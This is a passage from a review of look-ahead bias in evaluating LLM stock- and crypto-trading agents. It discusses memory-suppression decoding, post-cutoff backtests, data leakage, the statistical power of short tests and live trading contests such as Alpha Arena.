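In the middle column, the formula keeps all of the memory but gives the data more weight, so they gradually outweigh it. In the last column, a strength of 1 removes all of the memory but also doubles the weight of the data. A strength of 3 makes the model bet against what it remembers, which would push its backtest return below what its skill would earn. A fall in returns therefore does not show that FINCAD removed the right amount of memory.

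### Setting the strength by company and date

To set the strength, FINCAD has the model complete a phrase such as "After 15 March 2018, NVDA stock went" and reads the probabilities of "up" and "down". It converts them to an entropy $\hat{H}$, which is 1 when the two are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. A split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47. The same test on 12 dates between 2006 and 2015 gives the stock's average entropy $\bar{H}_s$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_s$. The strength for stock $s$ on date $t$ is then

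$$\alpha(s,t) = \min\left(\alpha_{\text{cap}},\; \alpha_{\max}\cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}\right)\cdot \max\left(0, \frac{\bar{H}_s - \hat{H}(s,t)}{\Delta}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta$ adjust for how much each model's confidence usually varies. The last factor is positive only when the model is more confident than usual about that stock. The middle factor reduces the strength when confidence hardly varies between dates, because Li, Wang and Ma take steady confidence as a sign of a general opinion, such as that Nvidia is a strong company.

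The rule could miss the clearest cases of recall. A model that recalls nearly every date equally well would also have steady confidence, so FINCAD would correct it very little.

The strengths don't follow the usual pattern of recall either. GPT-4o's recall, for example, was far better for recent years than for earlier ones. But for four of the five models, the strengths were highest early in the 2010–2020 period and then declined. Phi-4's average fell from 0.68 in 2010–2012 to 0.03 in 2019. Only Qwen2.5-14B's strengths rose over time, from 0.40 to 1.52.

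### What FINCAD did to returns

Li, Wang and Ma tested FINCAD on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, trading Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. Each agent started with $100,000, traded one stock and saw only data derived from its price and trading volume. In the 2010–2020 backtest, FINCAD lowered the final account value by an average of 67.1% for the most affected model, 45.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19.1% for Phi-4. It raised the final value by an average of 26.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, mainly because that model's result on Apple more than doubled.

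The accounts of Qwen2.5-14B ended at these values, in thousands of dollars:

| Stock | Buy and hold | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B with FINCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,379 | 1,089 | 237 |
| Microsoft | 654 | 652 | 255 |
| Apple | 1,106 | 982 | 806 |
| Netflix | 4,075 | 2,572 | 1,491 |
| Amazon | 1,355 | 1,237 | 889 |

Qwen2.5-14B trailed buy-and-hold on all five stocks even before the correction, so it is unclear how much of its profit came from memory. These stocks rose so much that any change that made the agent hold less of them would have cut its return. A useful control would apply the same correction strengths on randomly chosen dates, or subtract a prompt unrelated to memory. If returns fell as much, removing hindsight could not be the main reason for the drop.

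Chance may also have had a large effect on the results. Li, Wang and Ma used one random seed per condition and sampled the model's answers, because many decisions stayed the same when it always chose the most likely word. With sampling, a small change in the logits can alter one trade, which changes the account's holdings and can therefore alter many later trades.

FINCAD should have no effect after a model's training cutoff, since the model has no memory of that period to subtract. In 2025, its strength was zero every day for Phi-4 on the five large stocks, so the trades were identical with and without it. Qwen2.5-14B's results changed only on Microsoft and Apple, by $8,000 and $2,000 respectively. The two smallest models' results varied more.

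FINCAD was less selective with smaller companies. Qwen2.5-14B's account trading Crocs, the shoe company, ended 2025 at $98,000 with FINCAD and $58,000 without it. The model cannot have remembered that year, so something other than memory must have produced the confidence that triggered the correction.

Li, Wang and Ma also used FINCAD to rank 11 models by their Sharpe ratios on the S&P 500 fund. FINCAD raised the average correlation between the backtest and 2025 rankings from 0.78 to 0.85, whereas masking names lowered it to 0.55 and a stronger instruction to ignore the future lowered it to 0.48. But the gain depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from second to fifth in the backtest ranking and was seventh in 2025. For the other ten models, still ranked among all 11, the sum of squared differences between backtest and 2025 ranks increased slightly, from 19 to 24.

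FINCAD needs the model's logits, so it does not work with closed models that return only text. It is also not known how well it would work on larger models, which tend to have memorized more about market direction.

### Hidden or forgotten

Suppressing a model's recall does not necessarily remove the knowledge. Divergence Decoding and FINCAD leave it in place, because neither method changes the large model's weights. Suppression would be enough for a backtest if the memory no longer affected any order, but Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that some influence may remain when the prompt fails to elicit the memory. An agent that makes several model calls would also need the correction in each one, since an uncorrected report from the analyst call could pass hindsight to the trader call.

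Unlearning that changes the weights leaves the same doubt, and by Lopez-Lira and colleagues' proof, the model's answers alone cannot resolve it. Resolving it requires a comparison with a model that never had the information. Merchant and Levy had such a model for their general tests because they used MUSE, a benchmark that includes a model retrained without the text to be forgotten. MUSE gives higher scores to methods that bring a model's behaviour closer to that of the retrained model.

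Point-in-time models would allow the same test for trading. A researcher could take the 2024 version of DatedGPT, suppress its memory of everything after 2018, and compare its orders for 2019 with those of the 2018 version. Close agreement would be good evidence that the suppression works on models of that size. The largest models can't be tested this way, because they have no versions that differ only in having an earlier cutoff.

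### Writing rules instead of placing trades

In FactFin, the remedy from *Profit Mirage*, the language model writes a strategy as code, and the code places the trades. For example, the code might buy a stock when its 20-day average price rises above its 100-day average. Once the code is final, the model can no longer use its memory of a particular day.

Hindsight can still shape a trading rule that a model writes. A model trained on text about Nvidia's steep rise in 2023 could write a strategy for that year that buys readily and almost never sells. The code would contain no dates or future prices, and a reviewer might see only an ordinary trend-following rule.

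Having the model write trading rules limits how much its memory can affect the result. An agent that makes 250 daily buy-or-sell choices could use up to 250 facts about the future, whereas choosing one of 1,000 possible rules conveys at most about as much information as 10 yes-or-no answers. Yet one such answer, that Nvidia would rise that year, would have been enough to capture most of the gain. Rewriting the code frequently would also give the model more chances to use what it remembers.

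QuantAgent's model also writes code, but its Sharpe ratio still fell by about half after the cutoff. Memory may not be the cause of that drop.

A researcher can rerun code on other stocks and years with little compute. If a rule written for Nvidia in 2023 works only for that stock and year, hindsight or luck is a likely explanation. A point-in-time model could also write the rules, which would keep hindsight out of them if its training text contains nothing from after its cutoff date.

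FactFin's high returns in 2024–2025 do not show whether it removes hindsight, because that period came after the model's training cutoff and its training data did not include the outcomes.

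## Backtests confined to the months after the cutoff

A researcher can avoid a model's hindsight by testing it only on dates that its training text does not cover. This works for models of any size and needs no masking. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider such tests and tests of point-in-time models the only reliable ways to evaluate a model's forecasts. However, testing only after the cutoff produces a short record, and future information can still reach the agent through its tools and data.

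### Setting up the test

The researcher fixes the model version, finds its training cutoff, leaves a margin after it, and runs the backtest only on later dates. The market data can start before the test period. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), a benchmark for agents that manage portfolios, loads 252 days of earlier data to calculate indicators. This involves no hindsight, since an investor would have had the same data.

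A backtest needs a margin after the model's stated cutoff because the effective cutoff can differ from it by months. The margin also protects against later text that enters through the training that makes a model more helpful, although Lopez-Lira and colleagues know of no evidence that this training extends a model's knowledge.

In *OpenPM*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested five models on S&P 500 stocks from 2 March to 1 May 2026. They report training cutoffs ranging from September 2024 for GPT-5 to January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, so the test began about 17 months after GPT-5's cutoff but only about one month after Opus's. Every run passed the benchmark's contamination check, but the part of that check that covers the models' memory relies on the cutoff dates. A recall probe covering February and March 2026 would have been useful for Opus.

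A long margin also leaves the model with outdated background information. GPT-5 had to trade in March 2026 without any background from the previous 17 months, except what the prompt supplied. An investor using GPT-5 on those dates would have had the same problem, so the backtest is a fair test of the agent as deployed, but a less fair comparison of how well the two models analyze markets.

### StockBench

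*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on the 20 most heavily weighted stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The main test covered 82 trading days, from 3 March to 30 June 2025, although the paper's introduction gives the period as March to July.

Each agent started with $100,000 in cash and traded every day at the opening price. It first received every stock's opening price, its own holdings and recent trades, and up to five news articles from the previous 48 hours. It could then request more data on selected stocks, such as their price-to-earnings ratios and dividend yields, before choosing to increase, reduce or keep each position.

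The table gives the average of three runs per model. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the account's value from an earlier peak. The last column gives standard deviations between runs, calculated from the variances that Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Return | Maximum drawdown | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 2.5% | −14.9% | 0.7 points |
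| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 2.4% | −11.2% | 0.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.3% | −13.7% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | −14.2% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 2.1% | −13.5% | 0.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9% | −11.8% | 1.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.9% | −13.2% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.1% | −14.1% | 0.6 |
| **Buy and hold, equal weights** | **0.4%** | **−15.2%** | |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | −13.1% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.2% | −13.9% | 1.6 |
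| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | −14.1% | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.9% | −14.0% | 3.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.8% | −14.4% | 1.4 |

Eight of the 13 models in the table had higher returns than buy-and-hold, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns. These results contradict the abstract, where Chen and colleagues write that most models struggle to beat buy-and-hold. Nguyen and Pham repeat the claim.

The leads are small, however, and the simulation charges no trading costs. (Nguyen and Pham say that StockBench models these costs, but Chen and colleagues list their absence as a limitation.) In OpenPM, agents that rebalanced daily paid 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in costs over 44 trading days. Costs of that size would eliminate about half to all of the largest lead in StockBench, which was 2.1 points.

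The choice of stocks affected returns more than the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues cut the list to five Dow stocks, Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% and GPT-OSS-120B lost 5.7%. With ten stocks, the models gained 3.2% and 2.5%, respectively. Both did much better with the longer list, although Chen and colleagues conclude that agents do worse as the list grows. A buy-and-hold return for each list would have shown how much of the difference came from the stocks themselves.

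They also compared January to April 2025, when the market fell, with May to August 2025, when it rose. GPT-OSS-120B ranked last in the falling market and first in the rising one. Every agent trailed buy-and-hold in the earlier period and beat it in the later one. The earlier period may overlap slightly with Claude Sonnet 4's training data, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025.

Chen and colleagues say that the main period falls after the cutoffs of mainstream models, but they do not list each model's cutoff. They chose recent dates because they found that GPT-5 could correctly describe Apple's 2021 share price without searching the web. Asking all 13 models about April 2025 would have tested the chosen period directly. The researchers plan to keep moving the test forward as newer models appear.

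### What can still leak

A post-cutoff test keeps outcomes out of the model's weights, but an agent with web access can still find them online. Suppose the agent simulates trading on 1 April 2025 and searches for news about Apple. An ordinary search engine will return articles from later that month, and the agent can trade on them.

Limiting the search to articles published before each simulated trading decision excludes later articles, but pages can still change after publication, and a search engine's ranking can depend on later events. If it ranks articles by how many people later read or linked to them, the top results will favour stories that turned out to matter. StockBench limits its news search by date and then keeps the five most relevant articles. Chen and colleagues don't describe how the search service ranks articles, so it is unclear whether hindsight in the ranking affected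 the results.

Misdated articles in an agent's own database are a similar risk. Nguyen and Pham single out FinAgent's multi-step retrieval as vulnerable because its timestamp controls are undocumented, but they infer this from the design and do not measure whether future information leaks.

OpenPM handles this by giving every record the time at which an investor could first have seen it, and withholding the record until then:

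| Information | When the agent can see it |
|---|---|
| Prices in five-minute intervals | After the interval ends |
| News | 30 minutes after publication |
| Company filings | When the US securities regulator accepted them |
| Economic data | In the version available on that day |

The last rule matters because statistical agencies revise their figures. An agent that looks up first-quarter growth today may get a number that nobody had in April. Before searching filings, the program removes every document that was not yet public on the simulated date, so later filings cannot affect the ranking.

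Qu and Chen apply a similar date filter, called TimeGate, to all data, including the agent's memory and its store of past news. The store keeps articles from one run to the next, so without the filter, an agent replaying March could retrieve an article saved while replaying June. Qu and Chen also built two tests for leaks. One plants invented documents with unique identifiers and checks whether they turn up in the agent's output, and the other checks whether access to future data changes the agent's decisions. They did not run either test in the published experiments, so the evidence that the filter works comes mainly from its design.

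A developer can also update a closed model without changing its name. If a researcher reruns a backtest over the StockBench period on such a model in late 2026, the model's training text may by then cover spring 2025. Using an open model with saved weights avoids this. With a closed model, the researcher can request a specific dated version, if the developer offers one, and record the date of each run.

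Researchers can also introduce their own hindsight. Cai and colleagues adjusted their prompts on data that overlapped with the test period, so the people writing the prompts had seen months that the models had not. For this and other reasons, they do not claim that their returns demonstrate alpha.

### How much a short test can establish

A test of a few months gives a very imprecise Sharpe ratio. If an agent's annual returns have volatility $\sigma$, its average annual return over $T$ years has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by the volatility gives the standard error of the Sharpe ratio, which is roughly

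$$\text{SE}(\text{Sharpe ratio}) \approx \frac{\sigma/\sqrt{T}}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

This assumes that returns on different days are independent, and it ignores the usually small error in estimating the volatility. The last column shows the ratio an agent needs for a t-statistic of 2:

| Length of test | Standard error | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 44 trading days (OpenPM) | 2.4 | 4.8 |
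| 4 months (about the length of StockBench) | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The one-year figure agrees with the median interval width of 3.9 on Wang's leaderboard, since an interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Live tests have the same problem, and the one in *LiveTradeBench* (2025) lasted only 50 days.

An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would be a good investment, but in a four-month test it would earn less than cash about 28% of the time. In a four-year test, it would have only an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. Raising that chance to 80% would require a test of about eight years.

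An agent can also come first by luck. If 13 agents had no skill and their returns were independent, the best of them would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.9 after four months. The returns of agents that trade the same stocks tend to rise and fall together, which narrows the differences between them, but the top result in a short test still depends a lot on chance.

Recording returns more often barely helps when a backtest is short. OpenPM values its portfolios at 3,432 five-minute intervals, which improves the estimate of volatility, but the average return still depends on the starting and ending values. In the daily test, Claude Opus 4.7 had a Sharpe ratio of 4.32. That would be remarkable for a fund with a long record, but over 44 days it is only about 1.8 standard errors above zero.

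Comparing an agent with buy-and-hold on the same days removes much of the market's movement. If the difference between their returns had an annual volatility of 8%, its standard error over StockBench's 82 days would be about 4.6 points, more than twice the largest lead in the table.

A short test can be enough for a strategy with a very high Sharpe ratio. A strategy with a true ratio of 4.8 would, on average, reach a t-statistic of 2 in about two months. This is about the ratio that He and colleagues found for portfolios that used ChronoBERT to analyze news and took daily positions in large numbers of stocks. Agents that hold about ten stocks and trade once a week rarely have ratios that high outside short backtests.

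### Differences between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can make different trades on the same data. Wang compared 54 pairs of runs that differed only in the random seed, and the two runs in a pair ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 test, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart.

In Wang's masked runs, the seed also determines which alias each stock receives. But runs repeated with the same seed still differed by an average of 5.4 points across 24 pairs, so the aliases are probably not the main cause. Small changes to the code between the two sets of runs may have contributed.

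If returns across runs are normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With one run per model, the difference between two models would have a standard error of 6.5 points. Three runs per model would reduce it to 3.8 points, which is still too large to distinguish most of the models.

StockBench's results for GPT-OSS-120B show the same problem. Chen and colleagues report the model's return with 20 stocks and all the data as −0.9% in one table, −0.4% in another and −1.2% in a third. Such differences are unsurprising when the standard deviation between runs is 3.9 percentage points. The paper's test of whether news helps is also inconclusive, because the fall in Kimi-K2's return without news, from 1.9% to 1.4%, is well within the variation between its runs. Wang repeated this comparison with 18 pairs of runs, and removing the headlines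 changed the return by −0.3 points on average, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to +2.7.

How often the agent rebalances can also change the ranking. In OpenPM, some models score the stocks and another chooses the portfolio. With DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring the stocks, each of the five models chose a portfolio once and held it for the two months, and GPT-5 had the highest return. When the models rebalanced daily over the same dates, GPT-5 came last, although each daily result comes from a single run.

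More runs reduce the error from the model's randomness but not the error from the market, because every run covers the same days. DeepSeek-V3's returns in its three StockBench runs were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. This gives a precise estimate of its return over those 82 days but little evidence of how it would do over the next 82.

### Why the clean period expires

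A fixed test period eventually falls inside the training data of newer models, which have later cutoffs. The StockBench period was recent when Chen and colleagues published their results in October 2025. It now falls entirely before the stated cutoffs of GPT-5.5 (December 2025) and Claude Sonnet 5 (January 2026). OpenPM's dates are later, but they also fall before the June 2026 cutoff of Claude Haiku 5.5.

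Models with different cutoffs can be compared fairly only on dates after the latest cutoff. Wang's six models have cutoffs between December 2023 and June 2026, so fewer than half of the 217 trading days in the 2026 test fall after all six. Adding a model with a later cutoff would shorten the usable comparison period further.

When a model's training cutoff falls inside a test period, Wang also scores the run from the cutoff onward. This is reasonable because, although the agent may have chosen its holdings with knowledge of the earlier months, an investor at the cutoff would also know what happened in those months.

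Testing each model on all the dates after its own training cutoff would give older models a longer record, but differences in results could then come from market conditions as well as from the models. GPT-OSS-120B's change in rank from last to first shows how misleading such comparisons can be.

CLQT's rules call for a one-year backtest if the model's cutoff was one to two years ago, and a two-year backtest if it was earlier. In the published experiments, all the backtested models traded over the same year. Qu and Chen tested newer models, the ones an investor is most likely to use, only in a live simulation that lasted 18 trading days.

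Nguyen and Pham propose testing agents on 500 trading days (about two years) of uncontaminated data that include rising, falling and flat markets. The model's cutoff would have to be at least two years old, and the market would have to go through all three phases in that time. By comparison, the cutoffs of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 are only 11 months apart.

A fund could instead test its procedure for using models. It would backtest each period with the newest model whose training cutoff came before that period, then combine the results into one record. This resembles what an investor does in practice and could cover several years. The record would reflect the agent's design and the fund's rule for upgrading, so it would not measure how good the latest model is.

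### Adding a short clean test to a long backtest

An invented example puts numbers on the objection of Lopez-Lira and colleagues to checking a long pre-cutoff backtest with a few post-cutoff months. Suppose an agent has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 in a ten-year backtest. An investor thinks it equally likely that this reflects skill, in which case the true ratio is 1.5, or memory, in which case it is 0. The agent then achieves a ratio of 1.2 after the cutoff, which seems to confirm the backtest. The investor's confidence in skill should rise as follows:

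| Length of the post-cutoff test | Probability of skill after the test |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% |
| 4 months | 56% |
| 1 year | 66% |
| 2 years | 79% |
| 4 years | 94% |

The ten years of earlier data do not make the four-month result more informative, because the backtest would look the same under either explanation. The objection is therefore correct for a small sample but weakens as the post-cutoff period gets longer.

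A short test is more useful against an extreme claim. If an agent has a Sharpe ratio of 5 in a backtest and 0 over the next four months, the second result is about 2.9 standard errors below what the backtest predicted. That is good evidence that the agent lacks the claimed edge, whether the drop is due to memory, luck or a change in the market.

Using the long backtest to choose the agent can favor memory over skill. If a researcher tries ten prompts on pre-cutoff data and keeps the most profitable one, it may be the prompt that draws out the most memory. Running only the chosen prompt, once, on the post-cutoff months can expose this. If the researcher tries all ten prompts on those months and reports the best result, that result will overstate the agent's skill even though the model has no memory of the period.

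## Live forward testing

A live forward test runs an agent in the present market, with real or simulated money. The agent makes each decision before the outcome occurs, so no training text can contain that outcome. This removes parametric look-ahead bias even if the developer does not publish the training cutoff. Three of the models in Qu and Chen's live simulation have no published cutoff, but developers had released all of the models well before the simulation began on 15 June 2026, so training must have ended even earlier.

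Web search is also much safer in a live test than in a replay, because a search engine cannot return articles that have not been published yet. A simulated account can still introduce look-ahead bias if it fills an order at a price from before the agent read the news.

A benchmark with "live" in its name may still use past market data. *LiveOption* (2026) tests agents on options trading with data from 2025. One of its eight models has a stated training cutoff of January 2026, after the whole test period, and four have no stated cutoff. *LiveOption* acknowledges that the models may recall the outcomes.

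### What to settle before the first trade

A live test keeps the future from the model, but the people running it can still decide afterwards what counts as the result. Researchers should therefore fix several things in advance:

- The model version and settings. Developers updated the models during the live stock-picking test in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026). DeepSeek's excess return rose from 0.64% in the first part of the test to 3.2% in the second. The researchers credit the updates, but the market had changed too.
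- The prompt and the decision schedule. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, ran identical strategies on schedules shifted by 15 minutes. One pair ended at −$88 and +$21, another at +$9 and −$75.
- The capital, trading costs and borrowing limit, since each can change the return without any change in the agent's judgement.
- The benchmark, such as buying and holding the same assets. Otherwise the researchers can pick an index that the agent happened to beat.
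- The length and the stopping rule. Suppose researchers check an agent with no edge at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first result that is significant at the 5% level. They will find one about 19% of the time.

Barton and colleagues, who build and run trading agents at DX Research Group, learned the last rule from their own data. When they repeatedly rechecked one result, its p-value went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. They also recommend running identical copies of an agent side by side. In their fleet, agents with identical prompt templates ended about $3,500 apart, so a smaller gap between two different templates would not show that one is better.

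Some changes during a test are unavoidable. Qu and Chen turned off one model's reasoning for the final round after the model got stuck in an endless chain of reasoning. They disclosed the change, so readers can discount that round.

### Live benchmarks with simulated money

*Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepFund, an early live benchmark. The title refers to backtests that let a model draw on outcomes from its training text. According to *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), DeepFund's test lasted 24 days and covered five US stocks: Apple, American Express, Bank of America, Coca-Cola and Chevron. A summary of *Time Travel is Cheating* reports "significant limitations" in active fund management. With only 24 decisions per stock, the test could hardly show whether the models had skill.

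*LiveTradeBench* tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model managed one simulated portfolio of 15 large US stocks and another of contracts on Polymarket, where people bet on events such as a US recession. All 21 made money on stocks, with returns ranging from 1.8% for a version of Qwen3 to 6.3% for GPT-4.1. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, including GPT-4.1, which lost 33.7%.

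The published results table has no buy-and-hold return, so the stock gains do not show that any agent beat the market. GPT-4.1's Sharpe ratio of 2.64 was the highest on stocks, but over 50 days that is only about 1.2 standard errors above zero. The researchers also recalculated the returns as if each agent had held its portfolio from a few days earlier. If the agents had been reacting usefully to news, the delay should have lowered returns. On stocks, a two-day delay raised the average return by 0.03%, while on Polymarket delays reduced it by about 2%. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents were not guessing at random, but the stock result suggests that the timing of their trades added very little.

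*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang et al., 2025) tested six models on the Nasdaq-100, 50 large Shanghai stocks and ten cryptocurrencies. The agents received only prices, their holdings and a set of tools, and had to find any news themselves. Most had poor returns and controlled risk badly. The paper reports that agents beat the market more readily in the US than in China, and attributes this to the liquidity of US markets. It tested only six models over one period in each country, so market conditions in those weeks could also explain the difference.

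Qian and colleagues' own benchmark, Agent Market Arena, combines four agent designs with five models. It ran for two months on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, with one decision a day and simulated portfolios. These are the returns for InvestorAgent, the simplest design, with three of the models:

| | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 46.9% | −6.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 3.8% | −3.3% |
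| GPT-4o | 33.0% | −5.3% | −1.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.6% | −13.9% | −2.8% |

InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1 achieved a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla, a result Qian and colleagues highlight. Buying and holding Tesla had a ratio of 6.00 and a higher return. Changing only the model moved the agent's Tesla return by 30 points, although Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent's design matters more than the model.

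Some live tests are even shorter. *PortBench* (2026), mainly a historical benchmark, tested six models in real time for 12 trading days in July 2026.

### Agents in production

Barton and colleagues' record is much larger. It covers 90 days of trading by two separate fleets, spread over nearly six months of 2026 with a long gap in the middle.

The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, traded real money for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March. Users funded 3,505 accounts with the cryptocurrency ether, and a Qwen3 model traded each account in 12 memecoins, which are speculative tokens whose value depends mostly on their popularity. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit, and the median return was 0.492 times the money put in. The rules made profit difficult because each swap cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise by almost 5% before a purchase and sale broke even, and because the organizers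 periodically eliminated the weakest coin.

The second fleet traded perpetual futures on the exchange Hyperliquid from 8 June to 15 August. These contracts follow an asset's price and let traders use leverage, which means taking a position larger than their stake. With leverage of 5, a 1% price move changes the stake by 5%. If losses use up the collateral, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation. The fleet had 500 to 599 agents, most of them running on Qwen3.7-Plus with a simulated $10,000. A small part of the fleet traded real money.

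By 26 July the second fleet had lost $217,000, with all trades restated at the same fee. Without fees it would still have lost $148,000. Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with 1,961 human traders on the same exchange. In the week to 15 August, 15% of the agents and 53% of the humans made money. A week is a short window, and the humans came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may have been better than typical traders.

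Much of the loss came from risk settings. The 3.2% of closed positions that ended in liquidation accounted for 74% of the gross losses. Most of the liquidations came from agents that followed momentum strategies at the highest trading frequency, though these agents opened only 11% of positions. Median leverage across all agents was 5 in both calm and turbulent markets. Barton and colleagues found no sign that either fleet could predict the direction of prices, but even a fleet with a small predictive edge would have lost heavily with such poor position sizing. Simulated accounts paid no slippage (the cost of filling an order at a worse price than expected), so the same trades would probably have lost more with real money.

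### Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, the best-known public contest, in which models trade real money without human intervention. Its first season ran from 18 October to 4 November 2025. Six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency perpetuals with leverage of up to 20, at which a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the stake. They saw market data but no news. The Chinese portal Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the final returns:

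| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Together the six accounts lost about 28%. Qwen made only 43 trades, while Gemini made 238. The season had no Bitcoin benchmark, so these figures do not separate the effect of a model's decisions from the effect of the market's movement.

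Season 1.5 began on 20 November 2025 and ended in early December. Eight models traded synthetic versions of US technology stocks and the Nasdaq-100 in four parallel two-week contests, with $10,000 per model in each. One contest had no extra rules, one required strict stop-losses, one showed the models their rivals' standings, and one allowed maximum leverage. Business Standard reported in May 2026 that the accounts together lost about a third of their capital and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable.

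Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 34.6% gain in the contest that showed the standings. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418. An earlier version of Qwen had won the first season with 43 trades. Across all four contests, Grok 4.20 gained 12.1%. Its predecessor had lost 45.3% a few weeks earlier, in a different market.

According to Sina, Season 2 had not begun by 27 November 2026. Nof1 plans to test models of its own, with web search and more time to reason. It also plans longer contests and comparisons with buy-and-hold and simple momentum strategies.

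Losses like these do not by themselves show that earlier, profitable backtests were contaminated. Published backtests of trading agents mostly cover ordinary shares over several months, while Alpha Arena's agents traded leveraged contracts for about two weeks. Even an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would do worse than cash in about 42% of two-week contests, before costs, and leverage would make those losses much larger. A researcher would need a backtest and a live record of the same agent, with the same assets and trading rules, to attribute the difference in results to contamination.

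### Winners among many entrants

The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 live arenas, according to Business Standard. The median model was profitable in only two, but every arena had at least one profitable model, so an organizer or model developer could have announced a winner in all 11.

A contest is likely to have a profitable entrant even when most entrants lose money. If each entrant had the 6-in-32 chance of a profit seen in Season 1.5, and the results were independent, a contest among eight models would have at least one profitable entrant 81% of the time. Grok's gain is also no larger than luck would produce. If the 32 returns followed a normal distribution with an average of −33% and 6 profitable results, the expected best return would be about +45%. Real entrants trade the same market, so their results are not independent, but the calculation shows that the best result is weak evidence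 of skill. The median is a better summary of a contest, although it still has to be compared with a benchmark.

Selection bias is stronger outside organized contests, because nobody knows how many agents people tried. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a post, viewed 4.7 million times, that claimed a return of 5,860% in two days on Polymarket. Another account later debunked the claim. The article also describes a software engineer whose agent gained about 7% in 30 days on a simulated account, against 4.5% for the S&P 500. He repeatedly overrode the model to make it take more risk, so the return partly reflects his own decisions.

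Selection can also hide successes. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his website that when such strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". A firm with a profitable agent has little reason to enter a public contest, so weak public results are weaker evidence about private systems.

### Agents with both a backtest and a live record

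Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, tested the same methods in a backtest and in forward trading. They first backtested 32 methods on ten large cryptocurrencies over 2025, including six based on language models. They then ran 14 of them on the exchange OKX from 4 June to 21 September 2026 with simulated money, which traders call paper trading. Afterwards they also backtested those methods on the same 2026 dates. The returns for the five language-model methods that reached paper trading were:

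| Method | Backtest, 2025 | Paper trading, June–September 2026 | Backtest, same 2026 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold Bitcoin | −7.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen | −68.6% | 37.8% | 11.4% |
| FinGPT | −15.2% | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek | −43.3% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| FinMem | −20.8% | 5.3% | −6.6% |
| FinAgent | −41.1% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

All five models did better in forward trading than in the 2025 backtest, the opposite of what inflated backtests would produce. The obvious reason is that Bitcoin fell in 2025 and rose in the summer of 2026. If any of the models had learned about 2025 in training, that knowledge was not enough to make a profit in the backtest.

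Qwen's results in the last two columns differ by 26 points. Both columns cover the same dates, so the market cannot explain the gaps between them. Memory of the outcomes cannot explain them either if the backtests used the same models as the forward test, because those models existed before the outcomes did. The model's randomness probably contributed, since the backtests average three runs. The time the agents took to answer may also have contributed. It was about 90 seconds for Qwen and more than eight minutes for FinMem and FinAgent, although slower agents did not have larger gaps. A backtest and a forward test can therefore differ greatly without any look-ahead bias.

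Only one language-model method, Qwen, went on to trade real money, from 24 August to 21 September. It gained 3.7%, compared with 10.1% in paper trading and 6.2% in a backtest of the same four weeks. Bitcoin gained 11.6%. The three conventional methods that traded alongside Qwen all lost money. Across the four methods, the average gap between the intended and actual price was about six times as large with real money as in paper trading, so simulated fills may have inflated the earlier results.

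It is not entirely clear how Yu, Zhou and colleagues selected methods. They say they advanced the best performers in each category, but TradingAgents, which lost the least of the six language-model methods in 2025, does not appear in the later stages. They also say in one place that they chose five methods for real-money trading and in another that they chose four. One month of trading by one surviving method is too little to show how well backtests of language-model agents predict live results.

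### After the contest ends

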